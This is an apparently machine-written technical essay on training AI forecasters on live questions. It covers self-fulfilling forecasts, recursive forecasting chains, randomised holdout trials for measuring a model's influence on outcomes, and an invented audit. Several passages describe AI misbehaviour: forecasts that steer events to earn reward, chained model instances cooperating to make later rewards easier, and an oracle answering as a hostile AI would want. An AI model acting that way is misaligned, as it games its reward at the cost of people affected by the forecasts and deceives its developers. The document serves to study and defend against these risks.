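Many participants in these discussions think careful credit assignment is enough to keep a model from learning to make self-fulfilling forecasts. They argue that if nobody sees a scored forecast before its question resolves, training never rewards a forecast for causing its own outcome. Others reply that a sufficiently intelligent model could discover self-fulfilling forecasts by reasoning, even if it was never rewarded for one. One of them imagines an oracle that concludes that a hostile AI already controls its future inputs and therefore gives the answer the hostile AI would want. A sceptic called this scenario far-fetched and said that dangerous agents were a more convincing worry.

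Training in a live pipeline with hidden forecasts corrects the acausal oracle, but training on past questions does not. In the live pipeline, when the forecast is 0.325, the event's probability is 0.3775, so higher forecasts in every group earn a better average reward, and the disposition moves back towards 0.40. On events that are already over, an acausal oracle behaves exactly like a causal one, as Hudson and Treutlein note, and it may behave differently only after deployment. Training on past questions therefore gives the developer no chance to remove the habit of influencing events, although it gives the model no incentive to influence them.

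Careful credit assignment also has to cover decisions about which models survive. One participant described a learning rule that keeps a model's weights whenever it succeeds at a task and replaces them with random ones whenever it fails. Each decision depends only on the current task. After a very long time, though, the surviving model will be one that keeps succeeding, perhaps partly by making its later tasks easier. Gradient descent usually works against such behaviour because it moves the weights away from anything that worsens the current score. Krueger and colleagues found the same difference between ordinary learners and populations.

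### When one instance's forecast is another's reward

When a question takes a long time to resolve, developers may be tempted to reward the forecast before the outcome is known. In *Recursive forecasting*, published by the AI safety group Redwood Research in April 2026, Arun proposes a way to do this for models whose only goal is to score well soon after they answer. Asked about an election three months away, such a model may produce an impressive argument instead of an accurate forecast.

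Arun would divide the question into monthly steps. In August, the model predicts its September answer. In September, it predicts its October forecast, and in October, it forecasts the election. The developer rewards the August and September predictions for matching the next month's answer, and the October forecast for matching the actual result in November. If each instance expects the next to be accurate, its best strategy is to be accurate too. The method resembles temporal-difference learning, in which a program trains its current estimate to match its later one.

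The later forecast comes from the same model, or a very similar one, so the prediction target now depends directly on the model's disposition. An update that treats the later forecast as fixed still includes only the first term, and the final result ties the chain of forecasts to what actually happens. Selecting models by total score is less reliable. Suppose a candidate's chances are 40% in September, and October's news is equally likely to move them to 20% or 60%. The table uses squared errors to compare a model that follows the news with one that always answers 40%.

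| | September's expected error | October's expected error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the news | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Always answers 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The totals are equal, so a developer choosing checkpoints by total score would have no reason to prefer the model that follows the news. If the developer chose in October, before the result was known, it would prefer the model that ignores the news. Each instance's own reward does not have this flaw, because the October forecast earns more by following the news. Developers should therefore compare checkpoints only on their final forecasts, graded against the same real outcomes.

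Arun also acknowledges that a shared bias can grow along the chain. If each instance overestimates the next one's forecast by five points, October's forecast is five points too high, September's ten and August's fifteen. Arun argues that the bias should shrink because training penalises the error at each step. Instances might also cooperate to make later rewards easier to earn. Arun is unsure how serious this is, because repeatedly answering one question gives a model few ways to shape the world. He thinks the risk is greater if the model's forecasts are influential.

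Self-fulfilling forecasts remain a problem too. In Arun's example, several AI laboratories ask a shared forecaster whether their competitors will keep to cautious release schedules. It predicts that they won't, each laboratory decides waiting is too risky, and the forecast comes true. The problem becomes harder if the model also acts in the world between forecasts, for example by negotiating for one of the laboratories. Using the model only for forecasting would avoid this added difficulty, but Arun notes that it would make the model much less useful.

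As in any live run, the developer would have to keep both the forecasts and the chain's checkpoints private until the election is over. The September update trains the model on a view of the election two months before the vote. If the developer also updates its public assistant every month, voters can get that view from it in October.

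## Measuring what gets through and deciding what to close

The retailer's k of 0.30 came from invented numbers. A developer with a real pipeline has to estimate k by testing. An engineer can search the user logs in a few days, whereas a randomised trial takes weeks and turns some users away. It makes sense to run the quicker tests first, because they may show that the trial is unnecessary.

### Searching the user logs

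The easiest test is to check whether anyone asked the assistant about the events the pipeline scores. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar search to remove duplicates from a set of forecasting questions. Its program converts each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups questions whose embeddings are close. A language model then picks out the true duplicates in each group.

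A developer could match users' messages to scored questions in the same way, but the search also has to catch indirect questions, such as the supplier's question about shipping on credit. So the program should also pass loosely similar messages to the language model, which should judge whether an answer would reveal the assistant's view of the event. To estimate how many messages the search misses, an engineer can plant 50 reworded questions in a copy of the logs. If the search finds 40 of them, the true number of matches is probably about a quarter higher than the search's count.

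These logs can be very large. Li, Li and Wu found more than 1.7 million stock-related queries from the first half of 2024 in the records of one of China's largest AI services. Only messages from people who can affect the event count towards reach. The developer can usually tell from a business account which institution is asking, although a contract may forbid it to read the messages.

If the search finds no relevant users, the assistant contributes almost nothing to k and the developer can skip the trial. The logs don't include what people ask a downloaded checkpoint or a competitor's model.

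### Why a regression isn't enough

The next test uses data the developer already has. Let a be the assistant's answer, r a reference forecast from an unrelated source, and y the outcome. The developer fits

y − r = c + β(a − r)

over many questions. If β is 0.30, outcomes tend to lie 30% of the way from the reference to the assistant's answer. That could mean that the answers moved the outcomes, with a k of 0.30. It could also mean that the assistant influenced nothing but knew something the reference had missed. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, describe the general problem: a predictor gives high and low forecasts to different kinds of cases, so the outcomes would differ even if nobody had heard the forecasts.

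The log counts help a little, because if answers influence outcomes, β should be larger for questions that many users asked about. But Li and colleagues found that people ask more about large companies and companies in the news. A model also has more information about those companies, so it may simply forecast them better. Spiro's regression on crowd forecasts had a related weakness, because a crowd moving towards the truth also moves towards a good model.

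Comparisons between periods also have a confounder. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024), an earlier paper from Gower-Winter and Krempl's group, distinguishes "performative drift", which a model's predictions cause, from "intrinsic drift", which has other causes, and notes that both can happen at once. If more retailers fail after a developer releases a new assistant, higher interest rates may be the reason.

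An outage comes closer to an experiment, because it removes the assistant's answers at a time unrelated to the events. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) compared 21 full ChatGPT outages during US trading hours with the same times of day on the five preceding trading days. Trading volume among retail investors fell by 5.6% during the outages. Share prices also moved together less, and the paper concludes that ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs more alike. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) also found that investors' use of ChatGPT affects their trades and the market. It links this use to more informative share prices in the long run, while *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* links it to collective overreaction.

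These studies are good evidence that AI answers affect what people do with their money. They don't show whether prices moved towards the answers, because the data didn't include what investors asked or what ChatGPT replied. Some investors may also have switched to another AI tool, which would make the measured effect smaller than the real one. For the retailer, an outage of an hour or two is too short to matter, because its lenders take weeks to decide.

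### Assigning predictions at random

Gower-Winter and Krempl's method, published in July 2026, removes the confounding by choosing predictions without using the facts of each case. Each case gets a prediction of "yes" or "no" by a fair coin flip, people act on it, and a researcher records the outcome. The two groups of cases are alike on average, so a systematic difference in outcomes must come from the predictions. A chi-squared test then checks whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

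If the event happens in a share α₀ of cases after "no" and α₁ after "yes", and S is the sum of the two, Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate that each group needs

N = 3.84 × (2S − S²) / (2(α₀ − α₁)²)

cases. For shares of 47.5% and 52.5%, this gives 768. But with that many cases the expected result only just reaches significance at the 5% level, so the test would miss a real effect about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, 7.85 replaces 3.84 and each group needs about 1,570.

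They tested the method mainly by adding artificial effects to six ordinary datasets, on subjects such as loan approvals and crowdfunding. Strong effects were easy to find, but every sample size had a "region of indistinguishability", where the effect was too weak to detect reliably.

Gower-Winter and Krempl ran only one test without artificial effects, using data from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended items at random. They treated an item's position, left or right, as the prediction and a click as the outcome. They found that position affected clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect was tiny, and tests on samples of 100,000 detected it only 52% of the time. A position on a web page is a poor substitute for a forecast, but they knew of no dataset for studying the effect of predictions directly.

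The method assumes that outcomes arrive promptly, the labels are correct, and predictions affect all cases in much the same way. If a "yes" makes some events more likely and others less likely, the effects may cancel out and leave the two groups with equal averages. A negative result therefore doesn't rule out influence, although a positive result does show it.

### Holding answers back instead

A developer can choose at random whether the assistant answers at all, though it can't responsibly tell lenders at random that a retailer is about to fail. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a similar approach for medical risk scores, using the example of a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which prevents some cases, so a new score fitted to those records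 would underestimate the danger. The researchers would withhold the score from a random group of patients, who receive the usual care, and fit the next score to that group alone. They admit that this looks ethically doubtful, but argue that the alternatives make the score inaccurate for everybody.

The unit of randomisation has to suit the outcome. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) could randomise every web search separately because each search has its own click. Its browser extension rearranged the results of about 57,000 searches, and moving Google's top result down one place cut that result's clicks by 42%. A bankruptcy is a single outcome shared by all the lenders, so if the assistant answered half of them and refused the other half, there would be no separate outcomes to compare. The assistant must therefore answer everyone or no one about a given event.

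In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran a randomised experiment on 817 markets on the site Manifold. They pushed the price up by 5 points in some markets, down by 5 in others, and left the rest alone. After a week, about 7.3 points of the initial 10-point gap between the raised and lowered markets remained, and the effect was still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders, or with a forecast of the same event on another site, were harder to manipulate.

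For the forecasting pipeline, the trial could run as follows:

1. Put all questions about the same event or company into one group, including monthly repeats and questions about its bonds or suppliers.
2. Before anyone knows the assignment, record the assistant's answer and a reference forecast for every question.
3. Choose at random which groups to hold back, and keep the choice from the scored model and the staff who grade outcomes.
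4. Until a held-back question resolves, decline every request that would reveal a view of the event, in the assistant and in any other product the developer controls. Answer normally about the other groups.
5. Compare the outcomes by original assignment, even if some answers slipped through.

Lenders may take a refusal as a bad sign, so the developer should announce beforehand that it declines some questions at random.

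### Coding outcomes by direction

The developer should compare the two arms by how often outcomes fall on the same side of the reference as the assistant's answer. An outcome counts as 1 if the answer is above the reference and the event happens, or if the answer is below the reference and the event doesn't happen. Comparing only how often events happen would miss much of the influence, because some answers make events more likely and others make them less likely, so the effects partly cancel out.

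The two retailers each have a baseline of 0.40 and a k of 0.30, and the model answers 0.80 for one and 0.20 for the other. With normal answers, their bankruptcy risks are 0.52 and 0.34, an average of 0.43. If the developer holds the answers back, the average is 0.40, so the plain comparison shows a shift of 3 points. With coding, the average is 0.59 with normal answers and 0.50 with answers held back, a shift of 9 points. Dividing this shift, 0.09, by the average distance between answer and reference, 0.30, recovers the k of 0.30.

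This estimate covers only the answers the developer can switch off. It will also be too low if the reference is often on the wrong side of the baseline.

### Spillover and control questions

A lender who gets no answer about one retailer may ask about its main competitor and draw conclusions from that. Such spillover makes the two arms more alike, so the forecaster's influence is harder to detect. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market closely related to one already in their sample. Han and colleagues' resampling for *FutureWorld* groups questions by embedding and keeps one from each group. This would help prevent spillover, but the trial must also withhold answers to the questions that resampling removed.

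If a developer keeps linked questions in the trial, they provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. With three questions per group and a correlation of 0.5 between their outcomes, the trial needs twice as many questions as it would if they were all unrelated.

The trial should also include questions whose outcomes nobody can influence, such as tomorrow's highest temperature in Dallas. On these questions, the arms should differ only by chance. A clear difference would mean something is wrong with the trial. For example, the assignment may not have been random, or the program that looks up outcomes may have read the assistant's answers.

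That program can also make ordinary mistakes. Bosse and colleagues estimate that their automatic resolver, a team of language-model agents, gets 4.9% of questions wrong. If all those mistakes swapped "yes" and "no" at random, a 5-point shift would look like 4.5 points, and the trial would need about 23% more questions. Mistakes that differ between the arms are more serious. An agent that finds a newspaper quoting the assistant's 80% forecast of a bankruptcy may be more likely to report that the bankruptcy happened, and such quotations will mostly concern events in the answered arm. The developer should have people check a sample from each arm and compare how many questions in each arm never received an outcome.

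### How many questions the trial needs

The table assumes *FutureWorld*'s rate of about 320 usable questions a day, two equal arms, events with probabilities near 50%, and an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the 5% significance level.

| True shift towards the model's answer | Questions per arm | Days at 320 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,570 | 10 |
| 3.2 points | 3,830 | 24 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 61 |
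| 1 point | 39,200 | 245 |

These durations are optimistic. Many of the daily questions resemble the Dallas one, and if people can influence only a fifth of the events, the trial takes five times as long. Questions with a 90-day horizon add three months before the last outcome is known.

The shift equals k times the average distance between the assistant's answers and the baseline. If k is 0.08, answers 40 points from the baseline produce a shift of 3.2 points, while answers 10 points away produce a shift of only 0.8. The trial therefore works best on questions where the assistant disagrees strongly with the baseline.

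A good reference forecast also reduces the number of questions the trial needs. Rasooly and Rozzi included each market's earlier price in their analysis to gain precision, and a developer can do the same by analysing the outcome minus the reference forecast. The variance then falls from 0.25 to roughly the reference's Brier score. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 on Bosse and colleagues' questions, and a reference that accurate would reduce the number of questions per arm from 1,570 to about 840.

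Prices respond faster than outcomes and vary less. Rasooly and Rozzi calculated that 849 markets, or 283 per group, would give them a 90% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in price. With yes-or-no outcomes, the same test would need about 5,800 markets per group. A developer could therefore check first whether the assistant's answers move bond prices or prediction markets. But a price can move without any lender refusing a loan, so the developer would still need to test outcomes.

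If the trial finds no effect, the developer should report how large an effect it could have missed. With 1,570 questions per arm, the 95% confidence interval extends about 3.5 points on either side of the estimate. An estimate of exactly zero would still be consistent with a k of almost 0.09 if answers were 40 points from the baseline on average.

### An invented audit

Suppose a company trains on live questions, offers a public assistant, and has published an older checkpoint. Two competitors have trained models on its assistant's answers. An auditor examines the bankruptcy question, with a baseline of 0.40 and a disposition of 0.80, and arrives at these figures, all of them invented:

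| Route | Reach | Response | Slope | Contribution to k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users of the assistant | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.080 |
| Published checkpoint | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.027 |
| Distilled models | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Total | | | | 0.117 |

Lenders with 20% of the debt asked the assistant, according to the logs. The slopes for the assistant and the checkpoint come from the agreement test, and the distilled models' slope is a rough estimate. A trial on similar companies found a k of 0.08 for the assistant, which the auditor divides by the assistant's reach and slope to get a response of 0.50. Nobody can run such a trial on the checkpoint, because its users run their own copies. The checkpoint's reach of 0.05 is a guess, and if the true figure were 0.15, the checkpoint would contribute as much as the assistant.

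With a k of 0.117, the AI's answers raise the retailer's risk from 40% to about 44.7%, and the forecast with the best expected score is about 0.385 instead of the honest 0.40. If the company holds back its assistant's answers, k falls to 0.037 and the risk falls to 41.5%. The forecast with the best expected score then rises to about 0.396.

This assumes that the lenders who get no answer don't ask a related model instead. If they all switch to the distilled models, k is 0.047. If they all switch to the published checkpoint and react to it as they did to the assistant, they contribute 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.09, which is more than before. The total rises to 0.127 and the best-scoring forecast moves to about 0.383. Withholding answers would then make the problem slightly worse, because the checkpoint is closer to the scored model than the assistant is.

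### Which route to close first

The company should begin with measures that have no downside for users. It can restrict access to the stored forecasts, generate public answers separately from scored ones, and compare candidate checkpoints on the same outcomes.

Next, the company should postpone any further release of weights until the run's last question has resolved. The checkpoint contributes only a third as much to k as the assistant does, but the company can't recall released weights, while it can switch the assistant's answers off and on for each event.

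The assistant's answers are the largest route that the company can still close. The company should withhold them on questions where the logs show relevant users and the assistant's answer is far from the reference, then check whether those users have moved to a related model. The distilled models are less urgent, because closing that route would lower k by only 0.01 and would require the company to police what competitors do with the assistant's answers.

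This order would change if the assistant's users held less than about 7% of the debt. The assistant would then contribute less than the checkpoint, and refusing to answer those users would achieve little.

### When to drop a question

Removing a question from training ensures that the retailer's fate can't affect the model's reward, but it doesn't protect the retailer if the assistant still answers its lenders. Removal is the right choice when the developer can't or shouldn't withhold answers. For example, if people ask whether a disease outbreak will reach their town, the assistant should tell them what it knows, and the developer can leave the question out of training.

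Questions whose outcomes a few people can decide are also poor candidates for live training. Han and colleagues' benchmark includes questions about which words Google will use on its next earnings call. If one of the speakers consults the assistant, reach jumps from almost zero to nearly one, and no average from a trial would show that jump. The same is true of bank runs and other events with a threshold.

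A developer should train only on past questions if it can't search its logs, can't keep its checkpoints private, or can't show that k is small. A reasonable limit for k is 0.10, because at that level a developer would need millions of questions to tell the best-scoring forecaster from the honest one. The upper end of the confidence interval for k should be below this limit, not just the estimate. Past questions are a better substitute than they used to be, since Ye et al. and Afifi et al. have shown how to train a model's own searches on them.

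### What to record, and when to stop

An outside reviewer can check these decisions only if the developer keeps records from the start:

- every scored question, its group, the checkpoint that answered it, and the times of the forecast, the outcome and the grading
- every person and program that opened a stored forecast before its question resolved
- the number of matching user messages per question and the share of planted messages that the search found, without the users' text
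- the trial's plan and random assignment, lodged with the reviewer before the trial begins
- questions that never received an outcome, listed by arm
- each choice between checkpoints or training methods, the questions it was based on, and which model the public was using at the time
- the release date of every set of weights

Rasooly and Rozzi registered their plan in advance and published their departures from it. During the analysis, they found that 32 of their 849 markets did not meet their own inclusion rules. They removed them and reported that the main results were the same either way. A reviewer should expect mistakes like this and should be able to see how the developer handled them.

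If a developer finds that the assistant's answers to users influence an event, it has reason to change what the assistant says, but not always to stop training. It should stop training if that influence may be reaching the reward. This is the case if someone traded on a stored forecast, if the assistant reused scored answers, or if the developer chose a checkpoint by comparing scores from different periods in public use. The developer should then discard the affected outcomes and return to a checkpoint from before the problem began.

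The developer should also pause training and look for the cause if forecasts are too extreme only on questions that people can influence. A model that gains from its influence makes forecasts that are too extreme, and so does an overconfident model, but ordinary overconfidence should also affect forecasts of the weather. In the invented audit, however, the best-scoring forecast would be 38.5% and the bankruptcy rate 39.8%, and detecting so small a gap would take more than 5,000 similar questions.

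The developer should also pause if the arms differ on the control questions, because it has no reliable estimate of k until it finds the fault. The difference doesn't show that the model has influenced anything.

### Small research models and popular assistants

Most of these tests are unnecessary for a small research model without users, because its team has no logs to search and no answers to hold back. Han and colleagues, for example, describe no public service built on *FutureWorld*'s models. Such a team still needs to control who can read the stored forecasts, keep the daily checkpoints private until the last question resolves, and record both measures.

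The company behind a widely used assistant should assume that people are asking about its scored questions until it finds otherwise in its logs. One trial won't be enough, because users' habits and the model both change. Gower-Winter and Krempl describe how to repeat their test at intervals. The company could permanently hold back a random 10% of question groups instead of half. Detecting a 5-point shift would then take about 27 days instead of 10, but the assistant would have declined about 870 questions by then instead of 1,570.

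Those held-back questions are also the best ones to train on, for the same reason that Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues fit their new risk score only to patients who had not been given a score. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the total harm from holding patients out grows more slowly than the population, so eight times as many patients means only about four times the harm. A popular assistant may similarly be able to hold back a smaller share of its questions as their number grows. The assistant should train only on past questions for events such as bank runs, where even one published answer could do serious harm.
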